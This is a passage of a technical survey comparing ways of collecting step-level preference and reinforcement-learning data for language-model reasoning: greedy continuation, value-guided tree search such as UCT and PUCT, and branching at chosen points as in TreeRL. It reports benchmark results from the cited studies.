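| Model | Full search for every question | Imitating selected paths | CPO |
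|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 |

CPO roughly matched the full search while answering about 57 times faster. But CPO and imitation used the same searches, so CPO's advantage over imitation comes from the preference pairs and not from the continuation rule. Zhang, Du and colleagues never varied the continuation rule. They did vary which siblings counted as rejected, which made little difference, and they replaced step-level pairs with pairs of whole paths, which lowered accuracy.

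One result from Zhang, Du and colleagues counts against the deployment argument. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that need several facts, two rounds of CPO raised LLaMA2-7B's single-pass accuracy from 29.6% to 33.6%. When the trained models used tree search to answer, accuracy did not rise consistently and sometimes fell. They suspect that training made the outputs less varied, leaving fewer good alternatives for the search to find.

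### Following the rollouts

Tree-PLV trains a verifier, a model that rates finished solutions so that a system can pick the best one. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, build its training data from a tree of partial solutions. They score each candidate by the share of its rollouts that reach the known answer, then sample the next candidates from the one with the highest share. They call this best-first search, though it has no bonus for little-explored states.

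He and colleagues pair two candidates from the same state if their success rates differ by at least 0.375. They complete the better candidate with one of its successful rollouts and the worse one with one of its failures. The verifier learns to rate the successful solution higher at every step after the two diverge. It therefore trains on plenty of reasoning that follows a bad step, even though the tree never grows from one.

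The threshold would also filter out most of the meaningless pairs that come from dead prefixes. With eight rollouts per candidate, a difference of 0.375 means three extra successes. If four candidates each had a 2% chance of success per rollout, a gap that large would appear in about one pool in 600. A loop with this filter could therefore continue at random and store very few meaningless pairs, although it would still waste rollouts on dead prefixes.

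He et al. tested the verifier by having it choose one of 64 solutions to each maths problem. With solutions from Mistral-7B, its choices were right 82.79% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Math-Shepherd, the rollout-trained scorer described earlier, reached 74.91%, and a majority vote 67.55%. On 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, the figures were 26.80%, 21.20% and 17.00%. The lead over Math-Shepherd shrank to one percentage point or less on both tests when the solutions came from WizardMath, a stronger model.

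The comparison with Math-Shepherd does not isolate the effect of greedy continuation. Math-Shepherd labels steps on ordinary sampled solutions, but it also learns from right-or-wrong labels instead of pairs. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that pairs worked better than such labels even for whole solutions, so at least part of Tree-PLV's lead probably comes from the training method. They also compared their tree with one built by Monte Carlo tree search, but that comparison changed the scorer along with the search. They did not vary the continuation rule by itself.

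### Choosing by pairwise comparison

The self-rewarding method described at the start continues greedily, but goes back a step if all six candidates win equally many comparisons. This rollback is not a reliable remedy for dead prefixes, because six equally good candidates can trigger it just as six hopeless ones can. It should also be rare. Six candidates make 15 pairings, so if every pairing had exactly one winner, a complete tie would require two and a half wins per candidate. A tie can only happen if some pairings produce no preference or the model's judgments contradict each other.

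Zhang, Liu and colleagues first taught the model to write solutions in steps and to compare steps, then ran three rounds of preference training. Average accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. The baseline, an earlier self-rewarding method that rates whole answers, raised the smaller model's accuracy from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger one's from 57.1% to 55.8%.

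About four fifths of the larger model's average gain comes from two small tests. It solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and five more of the 40 on AMC 2023. The gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also let the larger model choose the best of six candidates at each step while answering, as it had done during collection. This raised its average from 55.9% to 58.2% before the preference training and from 60.6% to 62.4% after it. Training on the greedily collected data therefore added 4.2 points with step selection and 4.7 without, so it helped a system that selects its steps, but no more than one that doesn't. As with CPO and Tree-PLV, the continuation rule stayed the same, and the whole-answer baseline has no continuation rule to compare.

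### How close any experiment comes to isolating the rule

No published study appears to have trained a language model twice with the same candidates, scorer and pairing method, changing only whether collection continued from a random candidate or the best one. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) compares similar rules in a question-answering search, without any training. Choosing the next state by its estimated value gave an average exact-match score of 0.309, well above the score from choosing uniformly at random. This supports greedy continuation as a way of finding answers, but the states that lead quickly to an answer are not necessarily the most useful for training.

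Other methods do select during training, but they change more than one thing. *TSR* (2026) picks high-scoring actions at each turn when generating training data for agents, and compares this with ordinary sampling. Its beam search, which keeps several partial attempts in progress, also samples more actions than ordinary sampling does. *BFS-PO* (2026) branches from the most uncertain point of the best solution found so far, which changes both where the branches start and which path they follow.

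*MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest controlled evidence. It takes a complete solution the model already wrote, called the guide, and divides it into a few states. It then samples eight completions from each state and trains on whether they reach the right answer. The guide is a randomly chosen incorrect solution if the model solves the question more than half the time, and a randomly chosen correct one otherwise.

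Gao and colleagues want a good supply of both right and wrong completions. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a question, and let $p(s_1)$ be its success rate after a particular first step. Correct solutions contain more than their share of promising first steps, so continuing from the first step of a random correct solution succeeds at an average rate of

$$p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(s_1))}{p}$$

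Suppose half of the model's first steps lead to success 30% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then the average success rate $p$ is 0.2 and the variance across first steps is 0.01, so a correct guide raises the success rate to 0.25. The guide helps because the number of right–wrong pairs is proportional to how often the rarer outcome occurs, which here is success. On a question that the model solves 80% of the time, a correct guide makes failures even rarer and so leaves fewer pairs. An incorrect guide has the opposite effect.

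Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with different kinds of guide. Using random solutions as guides corresponds to random continuation, since they are ordinary samples from the model. Always using a correct solution is the closest equivalent to continuing from the best candidate. The last row shows the same training method without guides. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Guide | MATH | GSM8K | CollegeMath | OlympiadBench |
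|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard questions, incorrect on easy ones | 61.08 | 88.70 | 35.77 | 25.88 |
| Random solution | 60.21 | 88.60 | 35.06 | 24.96 |
| Random correct solution | 59.91 | 87.59 | 35.06 | 23.51 |
| None | 59.89 | 88.07 | 35.02 | 23.85 |

Always using a correct guide did no better than using a random one on any benchmark and did worse on three. It also had no clear advantage over training without guides, although guided collection takes about three times as much generation. The first and third rows use the same kind of guide on hard questions, so the difference between their results comes from the easy ones. This fits the idea that a good path is a useful place to collect feedback when success is rare but a poor one when success is common, as the arithmetic of dead prefixes and of the opposite case suggests.

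However, the differences are small and come from one model. Picking a random correct solution is also less selective than greedy continuation, because the solution only has to reach the correct answer and may contain steps that a scorer would have rejected. The comparison therefore casts doubt on always following successful paths, but it does not test greedy continuation.

To see where in a solution the guides helped, Gao and colleagues trained two models with DPO, one on guided data and one on ordinary samples, with everything else the same. They used 32 rollouts per state to estimate the success rate at each stage of solving 500 MATH problems. Both models improved at every stage, and the one trained on guided data was ahead from the third step onwards. Guided collection is designed to produce solutions that agree until late and then diverge, which ordinary sampling from the question seldom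 does. But random continuation also compares candidates that share a long prefix, so the gain at later steps supports collecting feedback throughout a solution more than choosing the best path through it.

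## The case for search guided by estimated value

Random continuation uses some of its budget on partial solutions that have almost no chance of reaching the right answer. Greedy continuation avoids many of them, but it keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step and never returns to the others. That is risky because scores are noisy. Suppose two candidates lead to the right answer 60% and 50% of the time, and the loop runs eight rollouts from each. The weaker candidate scores higher 25% of the time, and the two tie another 18%.

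A search guided by estimated value falls between random and greedy continuation. It mostly continues from the states that look best so far, but it also returns to states it has barely tried, so it can recover from an early misjudgment. Several groups have improved language models by training them on data from such searches. It is less clear how much the choice of the next state contributes. In the ablation that comes closest to isolating this choice, it accounted for about a quarter of the gain, but the comparison was between two kinds of tree search, not between tree search and random continuation.

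### The upper-confidence rule

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions over many rounds. Each round starts at the root, which is the problem with no solution steps, and moves down one child at a time until it reaches a state with no children. The search then samples new candidates there, runs a rollout to evaluate them, and updates its estimates for every state on the path. Because each round starts from the root, the search can leave a branch it has followed for a long time.

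The usual rule for choosing a child is called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, use it to collect training data for agents that shop online and answer questions. In the notation used here, the search moves to the child with the highest

$$\hat V(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(s)}}$$

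where $N$ is the number of visits to the parent and $n(s)$ the number of visits to the child. The second term is large for a child with few visits, whose estimate could easily be too low. It shrinks each time the search visits that child and grows slowly while the search visits its siblings.

In the earlier water tank problem, suppose 20 rounds have passed through the four first steps, each round ended in one rollout, and $c = 0.5$.

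| First step | Visits | Successes | Estimated value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Three quarters of 240 is 180." | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| B: "The pump removes 15 × 8 = 120." | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| C: "Three quarters of 240 is 160." | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| D: "The tank starts with 240 litres." | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

B's bonus is $0.5 \times \sqrt{\ln 20 / 3} \approx 0.50$, so the search goes to B even though A has the higher estimated value. If the new rollout from B fails, B's total drops to 0.94 and the search returns to A in the next round. If it succeeds, B's total rises to 1.19 and the search stays with B. With $c$ at 0.2, the search would have chosen A straight away.

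A variant called PUCT multiplies the bonus by the probability $p(a \mid s)$ that the model gives to the step $a$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) + c\;p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s')}$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking step $a$ from state $s$, and $s'$ is the state it leads to. With $c=1$ and 16 visits to the parent, PUCT gives an untried step a bonus of 2 if its probability is 0.5, but only 0.2 if its probability is 0.05. PUCT may therefore never try a step that the model rarely generates, whereas UCT tries every child at least once because it gives unvisited children an infinite bonus.

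### Choosing where to restart

The best-known program that uses this kind of search is AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It runs a tree search before each move, then trains its network to predict the search's choice of moves and the result of the game. The search explores alternatives to each move, but every game begins from the opening position. Other researchers have applied the same idea to choosing the starting point, which is closer to the choice involved in collecting step-by-step feedback.

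In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) developed Go-Explore, a method for games with rare rewards. They blame the failures of earlier methods on "detachment", in which an algorithm loses track of a promising area it once reached, and "derailment", in which its own random exploration keeps it from getting back there. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached and groups similar states into cells. It picks a cell, returns to it by restoring a saved copy of the game, explores with random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. Text prefixes are just as easy to restore. A greedy loop suffers from detachment because it discards the candidates it doesn't choose.

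Go-Explore chooses a cell $c$ with probability proportional to a weight, which *TopoExplore* (2026) writes out. For most games it is

$$W(c) = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\frac{\omega_i}{(k_i+\delta)^{p_i}}+\eta\right) + \sum_{j} u_j\,m_j$$

The count $k_1$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the cell, $k_2$ is the number of times it has seen the cell, and $k_3$ is the number of times it has chosen the cell since exploration from there last found something new. Each $m_j$ is 1 if a particular neighbour of the cell is missing from the archive and 0 otherwise, so the last sum gives more weight to cells with missing neighbours. The remaining letters are constants. The leading 1 gives every cell some chance of selection.

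This weight contains no estimate of value, but scores still affect selection indirectly. When the algorithm finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old route and resets the counts, which makes the cell likely to be chosen again (*Go-Explore*, 2019). In the game Montezuma's Revenge, one version also divides a cell's weight by ten for each level it lies behind the furthest level reached. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) is closer to value-guided continuation. It combines a weight based on visits with one based on score, and sets a minimum score weight so that low-scoring cells can still be chosen.

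Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing. In a simulated robot task, Go-Explore found solutions quickly, while a rival method that gave the robot a bonus for reaching little-visited cells found no reward in a billion frames, although it used the same cells. The bonus was therefore not enough without the ability to go back. Weighting selection towards cells with missing neighbours helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall.

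Board games provide a direct comparison with uniform choice. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, start some of AlphaZero's practice games from a position drawn uniformly from an archive. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, favour positions that the program has misjudged. They measure the misjudgment, which they call regret, as

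$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at position $s_i$, $z$ is the result of the game and $T$ is its length. They draw archived positions with probability proportional to $\mathcal{R}^{10}$, so a position with twice the regret is about a thousand times as likely to come up. As the program masters a position, its regret falls and other positions take its place.

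Averaged across 9×9 Go, Othello and Hex, the regret-guided program finished 77 Elo points ahead of ordinary AlphaZero and 89 ahead of the program with uniform choice, an expected score of about 63% in games against the latter. Uniform choice helped early in training, but its advantage faded. Tsai and colleagues suggest this is because a program can learn from almost any position early on, while a strong program evaluates only a few incorrectly. When they continued training a strong Go program, its win rate against KataGo, a leading open-source program, rose from 69.3% to 78.2% with regret-guided choice and stayed at about 69% with uniform choice.

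The comparison is imperfect because the regret-guided archive also included positions that the search had considered but never played. It is still good evidence that the choice of restart state can matter when everything else is nearly equal. But the successful rule favoured positions with inaccurate estimates rather than high ones. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a compromise in which the archive samples uniformly 30% of the time and otherwise favours undecided positions with a plausible move that the program has not yet played.

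### Tree search for step-level preferences

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used tree search to collect preference pairs for a language model. Their method for maths problems works as follows:

1. Select a path down the tree with the PUCT rule until it reaches a state with no children.
2. Expand that state by sampling candidate next steps, five at the start of a solution and three later on, and continue until the solution ends.
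3. Score each state as $R(s) = O(s) + C(s)$. The outcome term $O$ is 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution. The term $C$ is the model's own confidence that the solution is going in the right direction. The reward for a step, $r$, is the change in $R$.
4. Back up the results from the end of the path to the root, updating

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}$$

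5. After five rounds for each step of the solution, take one pair from each depth of the tree: the children of a single parent with the highest and lowest $Q$.

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value of a state is an average over its children weighted by visits, so the branches the search visited more count for more. At each depth, the method multiplies each parent's visit count by the spread in its children's visit counts, and takes the pair from the parent with the largest product. The training data therefore come from states that the search visited often and where it visited some children much more than others.

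Xie and colleagues also use visit counts to decide how far to trust a pair. They treat the label as wrong with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N(y_w)/N(y_l) + 1}$$

where $N(y_w)$ and $N(y_l)$ are the visits to the preferred and rejected steps. If the search visited the preferred step four times and the rejected one once, $\alpha$ is 0.2. With equal visits it is 0.5, and the pair teaches the model no preference. This treats lopsided visits as a sign of confidence, although a step with one visit has the least reliable estimate. With five rounds and five candidates, a candidate for the first step gets about one visit on average, so the search has little chance to revise its first impressions.

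A theoretical argument against using a fixed source of training data also suggests a reason to keep exploring. Suppose the model gives a bad answer with probability at least $c$, but the sampling procedure produces that answer with probability at most $\epsilon$. After $M$ pairs, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$, a model can fit all the pairs perfectly and still give the bad answer with probability $c$, because training cannot correct a mistake that never appears in the data. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 10, for example, this probability is at least 80%. The theorem covers whole answers, but a procedure that always steers away from a common error has the same weakness. An exploration bonus reduces the risk by sending the search back to candidates it would otherwise ignore.

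Xie and colleagues started from Mistral-7B after supervised training on maths and coding problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. The whole-answer version used a comparable amount of computation.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
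| No preference training | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Pairs of whole answers | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Tree-search pairs, all from the starting model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Tree-search pairs, updated during training | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| The same, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

Tree search beat whole-answer pairs by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA and by about one point on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but scored 0.7 points lower on MATH. Adding reference solutions to the search raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9% and improved the MATH score by a further 2.5 points. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the model's self-evaluation separated good MATH solutions from bad ones no better than chance. On hard problems, the quality of the value estimates seems to have limited the method more than the search did.

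The experiment does not isolate the effect of the continuation rule. The tree-search pairs differ from whole-answer pairs in having step-level labels, shared prefixes and states chosen by PUCT, and any of these could explain a gain.

### What shared prefixes add

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, come closer to isolating the effect of the shared prefix. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with several constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum word length or a required closing summary. For one dataset, they sampled 64 independent answers per prompt and paired good answers with bad ones. For the other, they built trees with PUCT and paired answers that branched from the same state. The datasets were matched on the number of prompts, the number of pairs, and how many constraints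 the answers in each pair met.

Tree-search pairs did better in 53 of the 64 comparisons with four or five constraints per training prompt, which covered 16 training configurations and four tests. The gains were small, averaging about half a percentage point on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. Tree-search pairs added about 1.5 points on IFEval when the better answer met just one more constraint than the worse one, but nothing when it met three more. Two independent answers differ in many irrelevant ways, which may hide a difference of one constraint, while a shared prefix removes much of that variation.

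Kim and colleagues doubt that the gains justify the extra complexity of tree search in ordinary settings. Their results also give little support to value guidance itself. Random and greedy loops produce pairs with shared prefixes too, without a tree.

### Search inside reinforcement learning

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, used tree search within reinforcement learning instead of collecting preference pairs. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and was barely improving. DeepSearch uses UCT to choose among siblings. To decide where to expand next, however, it compares all the unexpanded states in the tree at once, which Wu and colleagues call frontier selection. Each state gets the score

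$$F(s) = \lambda_1 \tanh\bigl(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\bigr) + \lambda_2 H(s) + \lambda_3\sqrt{d(s)/d_{\max}}$$

where $Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the average reward per visit of the state's parent, $H$ measures the model's uncertainty and $d$ is the state's depth. The function $\tanh$ keeps the first term within fixed limits.

Wu and colleagues adopted $\lambda_1 = 0.4$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.01$ with no uncertainty term, so the frontier score has almost no exploration bonus. It favours the children of the most successful parents, wherever they are in the tree. In a separate test on very hard problems, adding an uncertainty term with $\lambda_2 = 0.4$ made the paths more varied and halved the search time, but lowered the share of correct paths from about 18% to about 10%. DeepSearch can still return to a branch it passed over, but its frontier selection is closer to greedy search over a whole tree than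 to the upper-confidence rule.

Wu and colleagues added the components of DeepSearch one at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six maths benchmarks.

| Version | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70 | – |
| Basic tree search | 60.27 | −1.43 |
| New value update, same reward for every step of a solution | 61.38 | +1.11 |
| Separate reward for each step | 61.85 | +0.47 |
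| Standard normalisation of rewards | 62.27 | +0.42 |
| Normalisation by the mean only | 62.32 | +0.05 |
| Frontier selection | 62.95 | +0.63 |

The full version scores 2.68 points above the basic one, and frontier selection accounts for 0.63 of those points. Wu and colleagues call frontier selection the largest single improvement, but by their own figures the new value update adds more. Under that update, a failed attempt no longer lowers the accumulated score of a step that has already appeared in a correct solution. Basic tree search left the model worse than it started, so searching is not enough if the training signal is poor.

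Most of the gain from frontier selection comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it is about half a problem each. Accuracy fell slightly on AIME 2025 and hardly changed on the Olympiad benchmark. Wu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of 0.63 could be partly chance. The baseline, root-to-leaf UCT, is itself value-guided.

When a round of search finds no correct solution, DeepSearch selects one failed attempt to learn from. Choosing the attempt in which the model was most confident gave an average of 62.95%, compared with 62.09% for a random attempt and 61.90% for the least confident one. Wu and colleagues argue that confident errors reveal systematic faults, while hesitant ones are mostly noise. This choice made more difference than frontier selection, but it is mainly a choice of what to train on. It also affects the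 search, because the selected failure updates the values that steer it.

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepSearch with further reinforcement learning on independently sampled solutions. With about 330 GPU hours each, DeepSearch reached 62.95% and ordinary training reached 61.78%. Even with 1,883 GPU hours, ordinary training reached only 62.02%. This is a strong result for DeepSearch as a whole, which combines search with a focus on hard problems and reuse of correct solutions it found earlier.

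### Value and progress

Frontier selection compares states with different parents, which can make a high value misleading. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search that keeps two states and samples three steps from each. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from the other state raises it by 0.20. Ranking the resulting states by value may keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one, because the harmful step started from a better state. For instance, the harmful step might take the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and the helpful one from 0.20 to 0.40.

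Ranking the steps by advantage, the change in value each one brings, reverses the order. UCT avoids the problem by comparing only siblings. The problem remains in DeepSearch's frontier score and in CPO's search, which compares candidates from several parents.

Value is still useful, since a state with a 55% chance of success is a better place to search for an answer than one with a 40% chance. But a search guided only by value may abandon a partial solution that was improving. Setlur and colleagues therefore combine value with a measure of improvement in the score $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$. $Q^\pi$ is the value of a step when the model itself completes the solution, $A^\mu$ is the step's advantage when a different policy, called the prover, completes it, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Using the model's own advantages as extra rewards in reinforcement learning would add nothing, because the standard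 update already contains them.

A good prover has to succeed more often from some candidate steps than from others. Suppose the model succeeds from one step 5% of the time and from another 10% of the time. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a correct one succeeds 19% and 34% of the time, which widens the gap from 5 to 16 percentage points. With 64 attempts, it succeeds 96% and nearly 100% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 4 points. Advantages are close to zero both for a very strong prover, which can recover from almost any step, and for a very weak one, which fails from almost any step.

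In tests with Gemma 2 models, search using these combined scores was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the best with an outcome scorer. Setlur and colleagues also report that adding advantages worked better than the usual practice of relying on values, both in search and in reinforcement learning.

### What the search costs

Tree search on a single problem is hard to run in parallel because each round depends on the estimates from the round before. With the adopted settings, DeepSearch took about 189 rounds and 18 minutes per tree on very hard problems. A random or greedy loop waits for scores only once per step. Developers can search many problems at the same time. Go-Explore also picks 100 cells at once, but none of those picks can be based on the results of the others.

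Xie and colleagues needed about two minutes per problem on one A100 GPU, or roughly 30 days for one pass through 24,000 maths problems. They could usually stop after 30% of the data. Wu and colleagues saved computation by searching only the problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time.

More computation doesn't guarantee accurate values. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that step labels estimated from rollouts are often worse than human labels. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are inaccurate because they run a limited number of search rounds. They therefore train only on which of two steps is better, which is easier to get right than the values.

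The estimates are also less reliable for poor states, because a good search concentrates its visits on promising states and runs very few rollouts from poor ones. Best–worst pairing uses those poor states as rejected examples. A random or greedy loop that runs eight rollouts from every candidate uses as many to estimate the rejected one as the preferred one.

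## The case for ordinary chains with chosen branch points

In many training methods published for reasoning models in 2025 and 2026, the model writes complete solutions in the ordinary way, without any selection between candidates at each step. The training program then picks a few positions in them, the branch points, and has the model write new endings from there. Both good and bad solutions run to the end, so the data include what the model does after its own mistakes. The remaining decision is where to branch, which matters because each new ending can take thousands of tokens.

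The most common rule is to branch where the model was unsure of the next word. This rule has beaten random placement in tests of how many problems a tree of solutions can solve. But in a training comparison with branching at the midpoint, it lost more often than it won. Branching where the model's expected answer changes did better in that comparison, scoring between half a point below the best simple rule and about four points above it.

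### Growing a tree from finished solutions

Random continuation also produces an ordinary chain, with spare candidates at every step. Chosen branch points keep the chain but add siblings at only a few positions, and each sibling runs to a final answer that a program can check. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, build their trees as follows:

1. Sample six complete solutions to a problem.
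2. In each solution, find the two tokens (words or parts of words) that the model was least sure of.
3. Go back to just before each of those tokens and write two new endings.

This gives 6 + 6 × 2 × 2 = 30 answers. The endings reuse the text before the branch, so in a sampling test the 30 answers used only 12% more tokens than 16 independent solutions. The tree also needs two rounds of generation, far fewer than DeepSearch. Hou and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same compute. Their own method was about half as fast as independent sampling.

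### How siblings give a step its credit

Let $\hat V(s)$ be the fraction of correct answers among the solutions that pass through state $s$, and $\ell(s)$ the number of those solutions. Hou and colleagues treat the text between two branch points as one step. The step that ends at $s$ earns the reward

$$R(s) = \frac{\bigl[\hat V(s) - \hat V(\text{root})\bigr] + \bigl[\hat V(s) - \hat V(\text{parent})\bigr]}{\sqrt{\ell(s)}}$$

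The first bracket compares the step with all solutions to the problem. The second is the step's advantage over its parent, the state where the step began. Neither requires a trained scorer.

Suppose half of all solutions to a problem are correct. One solution branches into three endings, the original and two new ones. Two of the three are correct, so the value at the branch point is 2/3. Each correct ending receives 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83, and the wrong one receives −0.50 − 0.67 = −1.17. The opening that all three share receives (0.17 + 0.17)/√3, or about 0.19.

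If all three endings had been correct, the second bracket would be zero for each of them. The branch would then add nothing to the comparison between whole solutions, which ordinary chains already provide. When each ending succeeds with probability $p$, three endings disagree with probability

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3$$

This is 75% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 6% when $p$ is 0.98. Such settled states are common. In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model's first solutions to a problem were all correct, the branched endings were also all correct about 70–80% of the time.

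*TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about how much of a solution's outcome is still undecided. The value of a state rises and falls as the solution unfolds, and it ends at 1 or 0. From a state with value $V$, the squares of all later changes sum to $V(1-V)$ on average, which is 0.25 at a value of 0.5 and about 0.02 at 0.98.

But branching where the outcome is still uncertain doesn't guarantee precise credit. Suppose the value stays at 0.5 for ten steps and jumps to 1 at the eleventh. The endings disagree equally often whichever of these steps we branch before. However, a branch before the first step spreads the credit over all eleven, while a branch just before the eleventh gives it to the step that decided the outcome.

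### How this differs from picking the best candidate

Choosing a branch point selects only a position in a solution, so the original solutions still contain the model's mistakes at their usual rate. Each new ending is sampled fresh from the model, given the text before it. Greedy continuation steers the data away from mistakes because it selects the next step itself.

The continuations are therefore on-policy, but the mix of prefixes is not. A prefix with two extra endings contributes three continuations to the training data, while an equally likely prefix without a branch contributes one. The rule for choosing branch points determines which prefixes the data over-represent.

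Liu and colleagues also relax the on-policy condition slightly to save time. Their system writes new endings for one batch of problems while it writes the first solutions for the next. The new endings therefore come from a model one update newer than the one that wrote the prefix. This shortened TreeRL's training time by 8% without lowering its accuracy.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

Hou and colleagues measure uncertainty by $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the token the model wrote after the problem $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. They call this entropy, but it is the surprisal of one token, whereas entropy is the average surprisal over every token the model could have written. When a chain branches at a surprising token, the new ending will probably start with a different token. For example, if the model gave the original token a probability of 5%, a fresh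 sample will differ from it 95% of the time.

The comparison of this rule with random placement used 500 competition problems from Omni-MATH and a 14-billion-parameter model with no further training. A problem counted as solved if at least one answer was correct.

| Sampling method | Solved, smaller budget (%) | Tokens | Solved, larger budget (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches at uncertain tokens | 56.9 | 22,268 | 71.0 | 77,768 |
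| Branches at random tokens | 54.8 | 24,213 | 70.0 | 89,452 |
| Independent solutions | 52.4 | 19,858 | 67.4 | 79,367 |

Placing branches by uncertainty beat placing them at random by 2.1 points, or about ten problems, with the smaller budget, and used 8% fewer tokens. The lead shrank to one point with the larger budget. Random branching also solved more problems than sampling independent solutions, though it used more tokens.

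This test measures how well a tree finds correct answers, not how much a model learns from training on it. When Hou and colleagues trained models, TreeRL averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for reinforcement learning on independent solutions. But TreeRL trained on 30 answers per problem and the baseline on 16. When TreeRL trained on only 16 of its answers, its average fell to about 41.3%. At least part of the gain may come from having more answers, and the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of branch points mattered.

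Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. TreeRL averaged 55.1% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that samples independent solutions and compares each one's reward with the group average.

### Why uncertain tokens cluster

Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, point out that uncertain tokens tend to occur close together in a few difficult passages. A program that picks the most uncertain tokens one at a time may therefore spend its whole budget rewriting one passage and leave the rest of the solution unexplored.

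To fix this, they average the entropy over each sentence and branch at the start of the sentences with the highest averages. They compared five placement rules with a fixed generation budget, again without training. The diversity column gives the average distance between numerical representations of the sibling texts' meaning.

| Branch points | Solved (%) | Sibling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 0.0796 |
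| Uncertain tokens | 12.0 | 0.1065 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3 | 0.0853 |
| Steps that receive the most attention | 14.7 | 0.0874 |
| Uncertain sentences | 17.3 | 0.1049 |

Branching at uncertain tokens produced the most varied siblings but solved fewer problems than even spacing, which uses no information about the text. It did beat random placement, as in Hou and colleagues' test, but that doesn't show that uncertainty is a better guide than even spacing. Random placement is a weak baseline because it can also put branch points close together. Two random positions fall within a tenth of the solution's length of each other 19% of the time.

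The differences may come from only a few cases. All five rates match whole numbers of successes out of 150. If 150 is the sample size, branching at uncertain sentences succeeded 26 times and branching at evenly spaced points succeeded 20 times.

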